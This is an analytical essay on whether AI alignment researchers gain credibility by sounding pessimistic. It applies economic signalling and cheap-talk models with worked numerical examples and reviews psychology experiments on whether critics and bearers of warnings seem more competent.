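# Pessimism as a credibility signal among AI alignment researchers

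## What the claim says and what would make it true

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. Researchers disagree about how hard this is, how many years it will take, and whether anyone will solve it before someone builds AI that needs it. Some people in AI safety think that researchers seem more serious and more independent of AI companies when they call alignment very hard, and that this makes published estimates gloomier than the evidence warrants. Others reply that researchers and companies are too hopeful about their own work, and that gloomier estimates correct for this.

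### The researchers and what they estimate

Modern alignment research grew out of the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 founded the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is known for its extreme pessimism about alignment. Until recently, most academics dismissed the subject as fringe, according to the Transformer article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Much of the work now happens in safety teams at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which also build the systems those teams study. Most of the rest happens at nonprofits, which rely on a fairly small group of donors.

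A research agenda is a line of work with its own methods and its own idea of what would count as solving all or part of alignment. In "model organisms" research, as Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes it, researchers create small artificial settings in which a real model misbehaves, then test remedies where they can measure success and failure. OpenAI's 2023 plan was far more ambitious. As AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) summarises it, the plan was to build an AI roughly as good as a human alignment researcher and then use it to solve the rest of the problem, all within four years.

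Four years was an unusually explicit time to success, meaning the number of years an agenda needs to reach its stated goal. The other relevant quantity is the probability of success in time, the chance that an agenda reaches its goal before anyone builds AI that needs it. Both depend on how ambitious the goal is. A team that promises a good test bed can honestly give a much shorter estimate than a team that promises aligned superintelligence, so the difference between their estimates doesn't show which team is more pessimistic.

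### Four things called pessimism

People in these debates use "pessimist" to mean at least four different things, and evidence about one often does not apply to the others.

The best-known form of pessimism is a high p(doom), a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports that prominent researchers' estimates range from effectively zero (Yann LeCun) to 99% (Roman Yampolskiy). Field also says the online debate has become tribal, with "doomer" among the insults.

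A high p(doom) is different from pessimism about difficulty, which is the belief that alignment is very hard. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares of MIRI writes that a big reason for being pessimistic is that almost nobody is working on the technical challenges that look most central. Many people assume the reason is that the problem is extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level, which Soares calls "flatly false". Someone with Soares's view could become much more hopeful if researchers changed what they work on, even if the problem stayed just as hard.

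Calling alignment "hard" or "unsolved" is also a weaker sign of pessimism than it seems. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* in November 2025, and in it he judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned". Two months later Jan Leike, also at Anthropic, published *Alignment is not solved* and added in the subtitle that it increasingly looks solvable. Leike has described himself as an optimist for years. Neither title indicates much about how many years its author expects the work to take.

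People can also have low expectations of a particular agenda. A researcher may think that nearly all current work is aimed at the wrong target and still believe that a serious effort would succeed within a few years. A researcher can also do the reverse, describing the problem as close to hopeless and their own agenda as the best remaining chance. This complicates the claim about credibility, because that researcher gets whatever credit pessimism brings without lengthening the estimate that a funder would use.

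The last sense is temperament, which need not match a person's forecast. It matters here if it affects their estimates, and Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher who later worked at MIRI, suspected something of this kind in *Possible post on suspicious multidimensional pessimism*. Kwa noticed that MIRI's leading figures were gloomier than the average alignment researcher on several questions at once, including how civilisation would respond, how suddenly AI would advance, and whether easy alignment schemes would work. Kwa offered three explanations, all of which fit the pattern: MIRI's "optimism dial" is set too low, everyone else's is set too high, or all these views have a common source other than a dial.

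Of the four senses, pessimism about difficulty and low expectations of an agenda are the most directly relevant to how long the research will take to succeed. A p(doom) also depends on guesses about governments, competition between companies, and whether developers would use a solution if they had one. A finding that audiences admire people with a high p(doom) would therefore not show whether anyone's research estimates are wrong.

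### Four steps that need separate evidence

The claim that pessimism works as a credibility signal, and that it distorts estimates, is really a chain of four claims:

1. Audiences credit pessimists with competence or independence.
2. Researchers know this and respond to it.
3. The estimates that researchers report shift as a result.
4. The shifted estimates are further from the truth than the estimates they replaced.

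Whether pessimists get this credit may depend on the audience. Fellow researchers presumably care most about competence, while a journalist or a regulator may care more about whether the speaker is free of company influence. Pessimism may also stop earning credit past some point. The essay *When the Alarm Bell Is Silenced* complains that the safety community accepts only "managed pessimism", in which people may call alignment hard but are treated as cranks and defeatists if they argue that it is unsolvable. This is one writer's account and weak evidence, but if it is right, the credit for pessimism rises up to a point and then falls. Researchers who are more pessimistic than that would have a reason to sound more hopeful than they are, and public estimates would cluster around an acceptable level of pessimism.

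Even if pessimism is rewarded, researchers may not change their behaviour, because they might not notice the reward or might care more about accuracy. Other rewards favour optimism. Grant applicants have to promise that the money will produce something. Researchers inside companies may face direct pressure to give good news. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that there is "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for talk about the downsides. The same person may face both sets of incentives in a single week, with different audiences.

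Comparing what researchers say in public with what they say anonymously, or with what they are willing to bet on, could show whether reported estimates shift. A gap would be evidence of shading, which means reporting an estimate that differs from one's private belief because of how others will receive it. The comparison should cover numbers as well as tone, because a researcher can start to describe alignment as "extremely hard" and keep the same private and public estimate of ten years.

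The easiest step to overlook is showing that a shifted estimate is also a worse one. Suppose that a researcher privately expects an agenda to take 10 years but says 20 to sound serious. If the work would take 10 years, the researcher has replaced a correct estimate with a bad one. If it would take 20, because the researcher was too optimistic about their own agenda, the stated estimate is right, though for the wrong reason. When we measure errors as ratios, the two estimates are equally wrong if the work would take about 14 years. If it would take longer than that, the stated estimate is closer to the truth than the private one.

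So audiences could reward pessimism, researchers could knowingly play to them, and published estimates could shift as a result, all without making anyone's view of the future less accurate. Whether accuracy suffers depends on how optimistic the private estimates were. As Kwa's explanations illustrate, comparing two groups of researchers can show that they differ but not which group is wrong. Finding that out requires a record of predictions and outcomes, or good evidence about how researchers generally misjudge their own projects.

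### Shifts in belief without misreporting

Estimates can also drift when everyone reports exactly what they believe, unlike the researcher discussed so far, who believes one thing and says another.

The simplest mechanism is selection. People who expect alignment to be easy have little reason to spend a career on it, so those who stay in the field will tend to be more pessimistic than the average person who has considered the arguments. Within a single research agenda, selection probably has the opposite effect, because people join agendas they think have a chance. Researchers who answer a survey honestly could therefore be too pessimistic about the field as a whole and too optimistic about their own agenda.

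Deference is another mechanism. Ben Garfinkel argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that a decent number of people had become more frightened of AI than they needed to be, and that excessive deference to a few highly visible thinkers might be an important reason. Garfinkel also worried about "deference cascades", in which one person adopts a respected thinker's view and a third person, hearing it from both, counts it as two independent opinions. Garfinkel was most concerned about newcomers, who may not know how much experts disagree. The argument rests on Garfinkel's impressions and some anecdotes. It concerns p(doom) more than research timelines, though the same mechanism could also apply to timelines.

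Groups can also intensify a mood that no single member is faking. The essay *Consider chilling out in 2028* describes frightened people who reflect one another's horror until they reach a consensus on doom. Pride may then keep them believing it. The Effective Altruism Forum commenter violet hour observes that people who predict disaster often say they would love to be wrong. They would probably be glad if the disaster didn't happen, but it is less clear that they would like to learn that their prediction was unreasonable when they made it.

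An anonymous survey can help distinguish shading from sincere drift. Anonymity removes most of the reason to shade, so a researcher who shades should give a different answer there than in public. A researcher who has absorbed colleagues' gloom will give the same answer in both settings. Matching public and private estimates would count against deliberate signalling but not against the other steps in the chain, and the estimates could still be too pessimistic.

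### Which way the bias runs, with an example

An overly pessimistic researcher overestimates how long success will take and underestimates the probability of success in time, while an overly optimistic one does the reverse. That probability also depends on when dangerous AI arrives, so a researcher who expects it soon can give an agenda a low chance of success without believing that the problem is especially hard.

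To see the size of the effect, suppose the number of years an agenda needs follows a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the years follows a bell curve. This shape is reasonable for research, which can take many times longer than expected but cannot take negative time. If the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 1, there is about a two-in-three chance that the time needed is within a factor of 2.7 of the median. For a median of 10 years, the range is from just under 4 years to about 27.

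If the median is *m* years and the deadline is *D* years away, the probability of success in time is Φ(ln(*D*/*m*)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With a deadline 5 years away, a median of 10 years gives Φ(−0.69), or 24%. If the researcher reports a median of 20 years instead, the probability falls to 8%. A median of 5 years gives 50%. The table adds two later deadlines.

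| Median years needed | Deadline in 5 years | Deadline in 10 years | Deadline in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| 10 | 24% | 50% | 76% |
| 20 | 8% | 24% | 50% |

Doubling the median from 10 to 20 years cuts the chance of success by about a third when the deadline is 20 years away, and by about two thirds when it is 5 years away. Shading therefore does the most proportional harm to agendas already unlikely to finish in time. The size of the effect depends on the assumed spread. With a standard deviation of 2, which represents much deeper uncertainty, the same doubling lowers the chance of success within 5 years only from 36% to 24%.

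### Why this matters to a funder

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder linked to effective altruism, has given more than $205 million to groups "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024, according to Transformer, which it also funds. Someone allocating money on this scale has to compare research agendas, often with little evidence beyond what researchers say about them.

Suppose two agendas cost the same and face a five-year deadline. Their leaders' honest median estimates are 7 and 10 years, which give them a 37% and a 24% chance of meeting it. If the leader of the faster agenda doubles the estimate to seem sober and the other leader does not, the faster agenda appears to have only a 15% chance, and the funder wrongly picks the slower one.

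Uniform shading would leave the ranking of agendas intact but still distort the choice between them. Agendas with medians of 5 and 10 years have chances of success of 50% and 24%, a ratio of about two to one. Doubling both medians would raise the ratio to about three to one, so a funder who divides money in proportion to the chance of success would give too little to the slower agenda. All technical work would also look worse relative to alternatives such as efforts to slow AI development. Garfinkel similarly lists poor prioritisation among the harms of an excessively high p(doom) estimate.

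A funder who suspects shading might halve every estimate. If a researcher honestly reports 20 years and 20 is right, the funder who halves it will back the agenda believing it has a 24% chance of success when the real chance is 8%.

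## What signalling theory predicts about pessimistic statements

A funder who halves every estimate is guessing at why researchers reported what they did. Economists have studied such guesses since the 1970s, using models in which a speaker knows something a listener does not and has reasons to be less than frank. None of the models below is about AI, and their assumptions fit alignment research only roughly. They are still useful, mainly because they help us distinguish the complaint that pessimistic statements no longer tell us much about the problem from the similar-sounding complaint that those statements make us too pessimistic about it.

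### Costly signals

Spence (1973) asked in *Job Market Signaling* how an employer could tell able applicants from less able ones before hiring them. In his example, a less able worker is worth 1 to the employer and an able worker 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but an amount *y* of it costs a less able person *y* and an able person only *y*/2, in effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a set amount of education and 1 to everyone else. If the set amount is between 1 and 2, the extra pay makes the education worthwhile only for able applicants, so the employer is right to believe that educated applicants are worth more. Education is then a costly signal, which is informative because it costs more for people who lack the quality it indicates. Spence points out that if education cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice and the employer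 would learn nothing.

In alignment research, the researcher corresponds to the job applicant, an audience such as a funder or a journalist corresponds to the employer, and a public statement that alignment is very hard corresponds to education. The statement could plausibly signal independence, because a researcher at an AI company may annoy the company by making it. A researcher at a nonprofit probably risks less, though how much each risks is an empirical question. It is harder to see how the statement could signal competence, since a weak researcher can make it as easily as a strong one. A detailed criticism of a proposed technique would work better, because a weak researcher would struggle to write one that experts found convincing.

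Pessimistic statements might perfectly signal independence and still provide no evidence about how hard alignment is. If every independent researcher called the problem hard, whatever they believed, and no industry-tied researcher did, the audience could use these statements to tell who was independent, but not to judge the problem's difficulty.

Signals can also turn into formalities. Spence describes an equilibrium (a situation in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour) where the employer assumes that anyone without education is less able, so everyone gets some and it distinguishes nobody. Spence calls the result "stable prerequisites for jobs that convey no information". Alignment research could end up in the same position if every paper had to open by saying that the problem is unsolved. An author who left the sentence out would look naive, even though readers would learn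 nothing from it.

### Cheap talk

Many statements about difficulty are probably close to what economists call cheap talk, meaning statements that cost the speaker nothing, whether or not they are true. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk can still carry information, but only coarsely. In the paper's model, the speaker knows a number, the listener acts on what the speaker says about it, and the two would like somewhat different actions. The speaker reveals only a range that contains the number.

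Suppose that an agenda will take anywhere from 0 to 20 years, with every value equally likely, and that only the researcher knows the figure. The researcher would like the funder to plan for two years more than the truth, perhaps to secure a longer grant, and the funder knows this. The researcher therefore cannot credibly give an exact figure. If the funder believed it, the researcher would add two years, the funder would learn to subtract two, and the researcher would then add more. The funder can, however, believe a choice between two vaguer statements, planning for 3 years after hearing "under 6 years" and for 13 after hearing "over 6 years". A researcher whose true figure is 6 would like the funder to plan for 8, which is five years from either plan, and so has no preference between the statements. Anyone with a lower figure does better by saying "under 6", and anyone with a higher figure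 does better by saying "over 6", so researchers choose the statement that is true.

The funder loses detail, but its plans are still right on average. The researcher says "under 6" 30% of the time and "over 6" 70% of the time, so the average plan is 10 years, which is also the true average. Most of the lost detail concerns longer estimates, because "over 6" covers 14 years and "under 6" covers only 6. If the researcher wanted the funder to plan for five or more extra years, the funder could not believe anything the researcher said. Crawford and Sobel found more generally that talk is more informative when the speaker and listener have more similar preferences.

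Real researchers are presumably less cynical than this. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) divides most earlier models into those in which speakers can withhold information but not lie, and those that follow Crawford and Sobel, in which they can lie freely. Alignment researchers probably fall between the two, since many people who would never invent an estimate might still choose the gloomier of two they could defend.

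### Advice against an adviser's known bias

Listeners often know which way a speaker leans, and this can make some statements more informative. Calvert (1985) found that a rational decision maker who relies on imperfect advice may do better with a biased adviser than with a neutral one. According to the summary in *Efficient use of reference group cues in a single dimension* (Grofman and Norrander, 1990), this is because biased advice is more likely to provide information that changes someone's mind. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applied the idea to foreign policy, where an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can warn a leader about a bad policy in a way that a neutral adviser cannot.

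*Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) models why a rejection is stronger evidence against a project when the adviser leans towards it. Suppose the project's unknown value is equally likely to lie anywhere between −10 and 10. A neutral adviser rejects it when the value is below zero, which happens half the time, and a rejection then implies an average value of −5. An adviser who leans towards the project by 6 points rejects it only when the value is below −6. This happens 20% of the time, and a rejection then implies an average value of −8.

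Now suppose that the policy maker also leans towards the project by 6 points. A neutral adviser's rejection leaves the expected benefit at 6 − 5 = 1, so the policy maker goes ahead anyway and the advice makes no difference. The favourable adviser's rejection lowers it to 6 − 8 = −2, and the policy maker stops. The favourable adviser's approval is weak evidence, because it implies an average value of only 2, compared with 5 for a neutral adviser's approval.

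A statement against interest is a claim that would harm the speaker's finances, job or project, which makes it more believable. An industry-tied researcher who calls alignment hard is making such a statement, so a funder inclined to think the problem tractable should learn more from it than from the same claim by someone at MIRI. By the same logic, praise from MIRI for a particular agenda would be strong evidence in its favour.

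This reasoning requires the audience to identify the speaker's bias correctly. Letterie and Swank assume that everyone knows each adviser's bias, but alignment researchers can have conflicting interests. The head of a company safety team may want the public to think the problem is under control, but want the company's executives to think it needs a bigger budget. When that person calls alignment hard, it is unclear whether the statement goes against their interests.

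### Honest advisers who avoid looking biased

The claim about pessimism concerns a researcher who does not want to mislead anyone about alignment and shades their statements towards pessimism only to avoid looking like a mouthpiece for industry. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models this situation. One of its examples is a Cold War analyst who favoured better relations with Cuba but did not want to seem soft on communism. If officials wrongly concluded from the advice on Cuba that the analyst was soft on communism, they would discount the analyst's advice on other subjects too. Even an analyst who cared only about good policy would therefore have a reason to hide the opinion.

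In the model, an adviser sees imperfect evidence about which of two things is true and reports it to a decision maker. A "good" adviser wants what the decision maker wants, while a "bad" adviser always wants to push the decision in one direction, and everyone knows which. The decision maker cannot tell which kind of adviser is speaking. After making the decision, the decision maker learns the truth and revises their opinion of the adviser. The two then face a new question.

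For alignment, the good adviser is an independent researcher and the bad adviser is an industry-tied researcher who wants people to think that alignment is easy. Industry-tied researchers say "easy" more often, so saying it hurts any researcher's reputation for independence, and Morris shows that this happens even when the statement proves correct. Suppose that the audience initially thinks a researcher has a 50% chance of being independent, that independent researchers read the evidence correctly 80% of the time and report it honestly, and that industry-tied researchers always say "easy". By Morris's formulas, if the researcher says "easy", the audience's estimate falls to 44% if the researcher is right and 17% if the researcher is wrong. If the researcher says "hard", the audience becomes certain that they are independent, whether or not they are right.

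An independent researcher who thinks that alignment is easy must choose between giving good advice now and keeping people's trust for later. Morris proves that an adviser's statements carry no information if the later decisions matter enough relative to the current one. This result may apply less to researchers who consider the difficulty of alignment the most important question they will ever advise on.

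### A worked example

A simpler version with one statement and no later rounds can show how shading affects an audience's beliefs. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and a researcher is equally likely to be independent or industry-tied. Independent researchers judge the difficulty correctly 80% of the time and report their judgment. Industry-tied researchers say "hard" 30% of the time when the problem is hard and 5% of the time when it is easy.

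In a hypothetical set of 400 cases, the problem is either hard or easy and the researcher is either independent or industry-tied, with 100 cases for each combination. When the problem is hard, 80 independent and 30 industry-tied researchers say so. When it is easy, 20 independent and 5 industry-tied researchers still call it hard. Of these 135 statements that the problem is hard, 110 (81%) are correct and 100 (74%) come from independent researchers.

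Now suppose that independent researchers who read the problem as easy say "hard" half the time. The number of independent researchers who say "hard" rises from 80 to 90 when the problem is hard, and from 20 to 60 when it is easy. Of the 185 statements of "hard", 120 are correct and 150 come from independent researchers. Hearing "hard" is therefore weaker evidence than before that the problem is hard (the probability falls to 65%) and stronger evidence that the speaker is independent (the probability rises to 81%).

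| What independent researchers do | Statement | How often the audience hears it | Belief that the problem is hard | Belief that the speaker is independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | "Hard" | 34% | 81% | 74% |
| Report honestly | "Easy" | 66% | 34% | 38% |
| Shade half the time | "Hard" | 46% | 65% | 81% |
| Shade half the time | "Easy" | 54% | 37% | 23% |

A listener who believes every statement is right 71% of the time when independent researchers are honest and 64% of the time when they shade. Shading also increases the pressure to shade. When independent researchers are honest, saying "hard" instead of "easy" raises the audience's confidence that the speaker is independent by 36 percentage points. When they shade, the difference is 58 points, because fewer independent researchers say "easy" and those who still do look less independent.

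The same numbers illustrate Calvert's point about bias. Hearing "hard" from a speaker known to be industry-tied raises the audience's belief that the problem is hard to 86%, compared with 80% for an honest independent researcher and 60% for an independent researcher who shades their answer toward pessimism. Industry-tied researchers' pessimism is therefore the best evidence about the problem, but audiences would be wrong to treat it as a sign of independence. This result assumes that industry-tied researchers rarely say "hard" when the problem is easy, and it would fail if they also gained from sounding worried.

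### Lost information and bias

An audience that knows about the shading remains right on average. In the example, it hears "hard" in 185 cases and puts the chance that the problem is hard at 65%. It hears "easy" in the other 215 and puts that chance at 37%. Across all 400 cases its beliefs average 50%, which is the true proportion of hard problems. Similarly, in Morris's model reputational concerns can deprive the decision maker of information but "cannot bias the decision". Shading will make the audience wrong more often in individual cases, but its errors will not lean towards pessimism.

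An audience that has not noticed the shading still takes "hard" to mean an 81% chance that the problem is hard, and "easy" to mean a 34% chance. Because it now hears "hard" more often, its average belief that the problem is hard rises to 56%, although the problem is hard only half the time. The researchers behave the same way whether or not the audience has noticed, and the audience becomes too pessimistic because it fails to adjust for their behaviour.

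Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, worked out how much a speaker will exaggerate when some listeners are credulous and the speaker cannot tell which. If the speaker wants listeners to act on a figure that is *b* higher than the truth, and a fraction α of them believe whatever they hear, there is an equilibrium in which the speaker reports the truth plus *b*/α. If half of all funders are credulous, the researcher who wants funders to plan for two extra years will describe a 10-year agenda as a 14-year one. Sophisticated funders subtract four years and recover the true figure, which is more than they could learn in Crawford and Sobel's model. Credulous funders plan for 14 years. With a deadline in 10 years and the lognormal spread used earlier, they would put the agenda's chance of success in time at 37% instead of 50%.

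Exaggeration increases as credulous listeners become rarer. If only a quarter of funders were credulous, the researcher would add eight years. Having more credulous listeners limits the exaggeration because the speaker wants them to plan for slightly too long, but not far too long. Warning people about exaggeration could therefore leave those who missed the warning further from the truth than before.

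Sophisticated listeners can work out the speaker's exact estimate only if the speaker has room to exaggerate. Ottaviani and Squintani find that when the scale has an end, statements near that end bunch together and become vague. A probability cannot fall below zero, whereas a number of years has no upper limit. If an agenda already looks unlikely to finish in time, shading may therefore destroy more information in an estimate of its chance of doing so than in an estimate of how long it will take, even for an expert audience.

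Listeners also need to know who is shading. Braghieri (2024) studied this in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* by asking students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to rate their agreement with statements on sensitive subjects such as reparations for slavery. Braghieri promised some students anonymity and hinted to others that fellow students might see their answers and names. In the 2021 draft, answers from students who expected an audience were 0.24 standard deviations closer to the view that students considered acceptable on campus, and 25% to 50% less informative about the students' characteristics and behaviour. Orlando's *Political opinions under pressure* gives a range of 30% to 50% for the published study.

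Braghieri then asked other students to estimate the average private answers from the public ones. They did fairly well, but most failed to identify political ideology as the main factor in who shaded their answers. Moderates and conservatives had shifted theirs much more than liberals had. The study covered students' political opinions rather than specialists' technical forecasts, so the sizes of these shifts may not carry over to alignment, but the distinction between average and individual shading should. If every researcher doubled their estimate, a funder could recover the private estimates by halving each one. If only half of them did, the funder could correct the average but would not know whether a particular estimate of 20 years meant 10 or 20.

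Anyone who averages published estimates at face value is in the same position as the credulous funder. Collecting more estimates does not help, because the errors from shading are all in the same direction.

### What changes if industry-tied researchers copy the pessimists

The worked example assumes that industry-tied researchers keep saying "easy" even though saying "hard" earns credit. They could start saying "hard" too, and the effect depends on how they do it. If both groups reported honestly, "hard" would imply an 80% chance that the problem is hard and "easy" a 20% chance. A listener who believed each statement would be right 80% of the time, up from 71%. Morris calls this the discipline effect, in which biased advisers give less biased advice because they care about their reputations, and the audience benefits.

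Copying is harmful if industry-tied researchers copy only the tone. Suppose independent researchers shade as before, saying "hard" in 75% of cases overall, and industry-tied researchers say it equally often regardless of the evidence. Hearing "hard" then raises a listener's belief that the problem is hard only from 50% to 55%, and the belief that the speaker is independent stays at 50%.

Perfect copying is unlikely to last, however. Once saying "hard" earns no credit, independent researchers have no reputational reason to shade their statements, and industry-tied researchers who prefer to say "easy" lose nothing by saying it. Morris proves that whenever statements carry any information, biased advisers make their preferred claim more often than good advisers do. The model therefore predicts that credit for pessimism will shrink as company researchers adopt pessimistic language, but will not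 disappear as long as audiences learn something from what researchers say.

### What changes if the audience rewards optimism

Grant-makers and employers may instead reward researchers for saying "easy". Suppose that independent researchers who judge the problem to be hard say "easy" half the time, and industry-tied researchers behave as in the original example. After hearing "easy", an informed audience would then put the chance that the problem is hard at 41%, up from 34%. An audience that took the statements at face value would be too optimistic, putting the chance at 44% on average when the true proportion was 50%.

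In Morris's model, an honest adviser leans away from whichever bias the audience suspects. Honest researchers will therefore lean towards "hard" if people suspect company researchers of playing down the problem, and towards "easy" if people suspect safety nonprofits of exaggerating it to raise money. So the models give no more reason to think published estimates are too gloomy than to think they are too hopeful.

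Some audiences may suspect bias in both directions. Morris finds that if advisers can make only two statements, and might be biased in either direction to the same degree, honest reporting is always an equilibrium. With a wider choice of statements, advisers cluster in the middle. The "managed pessimism" that *When the Alarm Bell Is Silenced* criticizes would fit this pattern. Researchers who expected an agenda to take 2 years, or 100, would then have a reason to give a less extreme figure, and published estimates would understate how much researchers disagree.

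Morris's result also depends on the adviser's evidence being soft, meaning that it rests on expert judgement nobody else can check. Morris notes that concern for reputation could make advisers tell the truth if they could prove afterwards what they had seen. Overall verdicts on the difficulty of alignment and forecasts of how many years an agenda needs are among the softest kinds of evidence. Shading should therefore be more common in them than in reports of experiments that other researchers can repeat.

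## Experiments on whether bad news makes a speaker seem competent

In Morris's model, pessimists gain credibility only because the audience suspects other speakers of leaning towards optimism. Psychologists have looked for a simpler effect, in which people think a speaker more competent just for bringing bad news. This effect would not depend on whom the audience suspects, so if it is real, pessimists could keep some of their credibility even after company researchers had learned to sound equally worried. None of the experiments was about AI, and nearly all the participants were students or members of the public.

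### Harsh book reviewers

The best-known evidence is the psychologist Teresa Amabile's *Brilliant but Cruel* (1983). According to The Dish (2014), Amabile took two New York Times book reviews by the same person, removed the name, and edited each into a positive and a negative version. She showed excerpts to 55 students, roughly half of them men, and asked them to judge the reviewer's intelligence. The students thought the negative reviewer was smarter ("by a lot", in Amabile's words) and more competent, but also crueller and less warm. According to Adam Grant's book *Originals*, as quoted by the blogger ashwin153, they rated the negative reviewer 14% higher for intelligence and 16% higher for literary expertise.

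One objection to using edited reviews is that the negative versions may simply have been better written. Across her two experiments, Amabile also used excerpts from real positive and negative reviews. Students still rated negative reviewers as more intelligent, competent and expert, even when independent judges had rated the content of the positive review as better and more forceful. This is good evidence that the students were responding to the verdict rather than the quality of the writing. Amabile acknowledged that earlier research using different methods seemed to contradict her results.

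Part of the effect may come from comparing two people. Kervyn and colleagues (2016) describe a "compensation effect", in which judging someone as more competent encourages people to judge them as less warm, and vice versa. Someone comparing a kind reviewer with a harsh one may therefore judge the kind one less clever. This would fit Amabile's ratings even if people had no special respect for negativity.

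Steven Pinker, among others, has extended the finding from critics of books to critics of society. In alignment, the closest parallel to Amabile's negative reviewer is a researcher who publishes a scathing assessment of another team's agenda. A researcher who says that their own agenda needs 20 years is more like a novelist giving their own book a bad review, and the experiments do not show how people judge that.

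### Do people criticise in order to seem clever?

Amabile's finding that students rewarded criticism doesn't show that critics seek the reward, but other experiments provide some evidence that they do. Justin Berg's chapter in *Creativity at Work* (2020, edited by Reiter-Palmon, Fisher and Mueller) discusses two 1982 experiments by Amabile and Glazebrook. They made some evaluators feel insecure about their intellectual standing, or led them to expect a higher-status audience, and these evaluators gave more negative evaluations. Inverse describes a similar study in which participants assessed a film and an essay while trying either to appear smart or to be liked. Those trying to appear smart rated both lower.

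These results are suggestive evidence for the second step of the claim about alignment, that researchers know pessimism earns them credit and respond to it. But the results concern opinions that had no consequences for the people who gave them and that nobody will ever check. An alignment researcher who gives a gloomy estimate may have to defend it to colleagues for years.

Berg calls the temptation to tear down other people's ideas the "cruelty incentive", and points out that tearing down ideas probably takes much less effort than having good ones. On Spence's account of signalling, an audience should learn little about ability from an act that anyone can perform so easily. The students in Amabile's experiment still took it as a sign of ability. They were either making a mistake or believed that finding faults takes some skill.

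Berg asks whether harsh judges are good at judging, rather than repeating Amabile's experiments. He draws on his own study of the circus industry, in which circus professionals predicted how well new acts would do with audiences. He compared their predictions with the reactions of a large sample of audience members. Creators predicted the success of other creators' acts better than managers did, especially for the most novel acts, and managers did no better than lay people. Creators also liked all the acts more than managers did, and people who liked the acts more tended to make more accurate forecasts.

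In this industry, the harsher judges were the worse forecasters. It is hard to say how much harshness contributed, because creators and managers do different work, and a follow-up experiment suggested that generating ideas helped creators to recognise good ones. Creators also overrated their own acts. The study therefore supports generosity towards other people's ideas but gives a reason to discount what people say about their own. Audiences also react soon after an act is performed, whereas alignment agendas rarely get such quick feedback.

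### Warnings in product descriptions

A researcher who calls alignment hard is often giving a warning as well as a criticism. In *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence*, Boyer and Parren (2015) tested whether warnings make their writers seem more competent. Participants recruited online in the United States read pairs of texts supposedly written by a business's employees about one of its products. The two texts gave nearly the same information in different words, except that one contained a sentence about a danger. For example, one text about a trek in the Amazon mentioned leeches that could cause serious burns, while its counterpart mentioned colourful birds and flowers. Participants then said which writer seemed more competent, or that they didn't know.

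The other text contained a neutral sentence in Study 1 and a negative sentence meant to be less of a warning in Studies 2 and 3. Boyer and Parren excluded anyone who finished in under two minutes, which left 111 people in Study 1, 129 in Study 2 and 128 in Study 3.

| Study | Product | Chose the warning author | Chose the other author | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (neutral control) | Amazon trek | 73.0% | 21.6% | 5.4% |
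| 1 | Computer program | 68.5% | 26.1% | 5.4% |
| 1 | Stew recipe | 55.9% | 40.5% | 3.6% |
| 2 (negative control) | Amazon trek | 71.3% | 24.8% | 3.9% |
| 2 | Computer program | 72.9% | 24.0% | 3.1% |
| 2 | Stew recipe | 60.5% | 34.9% | 4.7% |
| 3 (negative control) | Seaside resort | 42.5% | 57.5% | 0% |
| 3 | Baby diapers | 48.8% | 51.2% | 0% |
| 3 | Washing machine | 66.9% | 33.1% | 0% |

Boyer and Parren tested whether more than a third of participants chose the warning author, because there were three possible answers. This standard is too easy to meet, because hardly anyone chose "don't know". People with no preference would therefore have split about evenly between the two authors, so the fair comparison is with a half. By that standard, the stew result in Study 1 is no longer statistically significant. In that case, 62 people chose the warning author and 45 chose the other, and chance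 alone would produce a gap at least this large more than one time in ten. The other five results in Studies 1 and 2 remain significant.

The choice of standard also matters in Study 3. Boyer and Parren predicted an effect only for the washing machine, because people in an earlier test saw little difference in danger between the two versions of the other texts. They reported chance results for the resort and the diapers, which is correct if chance is a half. If chance were a third, both would count as positive results, and the prediction would have failed. On the stricter standard of a half, the study supports the idea that the effect depends on danger.

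Study 2 is the most informative for the claim about alignment because it tested a small-scale version of "this is hard and will take years". This negative sentence said that people might need a long time to learn a computer program because its manual was so complicated. The warning said that pressing certain keys during installation might damage the hard disk. Participants preferred the warning's author by about three to one. In Study 1, participants had preferred the same warning's author by almost the same margin when the other author had merely written that the installer would check the disk. Comparing separate groups is imprecise, and nobody compared the negative and neutral sentences directly, but there is no sign that saying something was difficult earned any more credit than saying something neutral.

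This is in tension with Amabile's result, in which negativity alone seemed to be enough to make a reviewer seem competent. A possible explanation is that her reviewers appeared to be judging a book, whereas an employee who mentions a complicated manual is only reporting a drawback. If so, a detailed criticism of an alignment technique should earn a researcher more credit than a general remark that alignment is hard.

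### Credit that depends on a comparison

A warning might make its author look good, or it might make an author who leaves one out look careless. To separate these possibilities, Boyer and Parren showed 69 people the texts one after the other in Study 4 and asked them to rate how useful each was on a seven-point scale. The first text people read got an average rating of 5.4 if it had a warning and 5.5 if it did not. People rated warnings higher when they came second than when they came first. They rated neutral texts somewhat lower when those came second, but this drop fell just short of statistical significance.

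So a warning got no credit when people read it on its own. The question was about usefulness, not competence, but if the same is true of competence, pessimists should get the most credit when audiences hear a pessimist and an optimist in quick succession, as in a public debate or a news story that quotes both. They should get less when a funder reads a single proposal, and an intermediate amount when a funder reads a stack of proposals.

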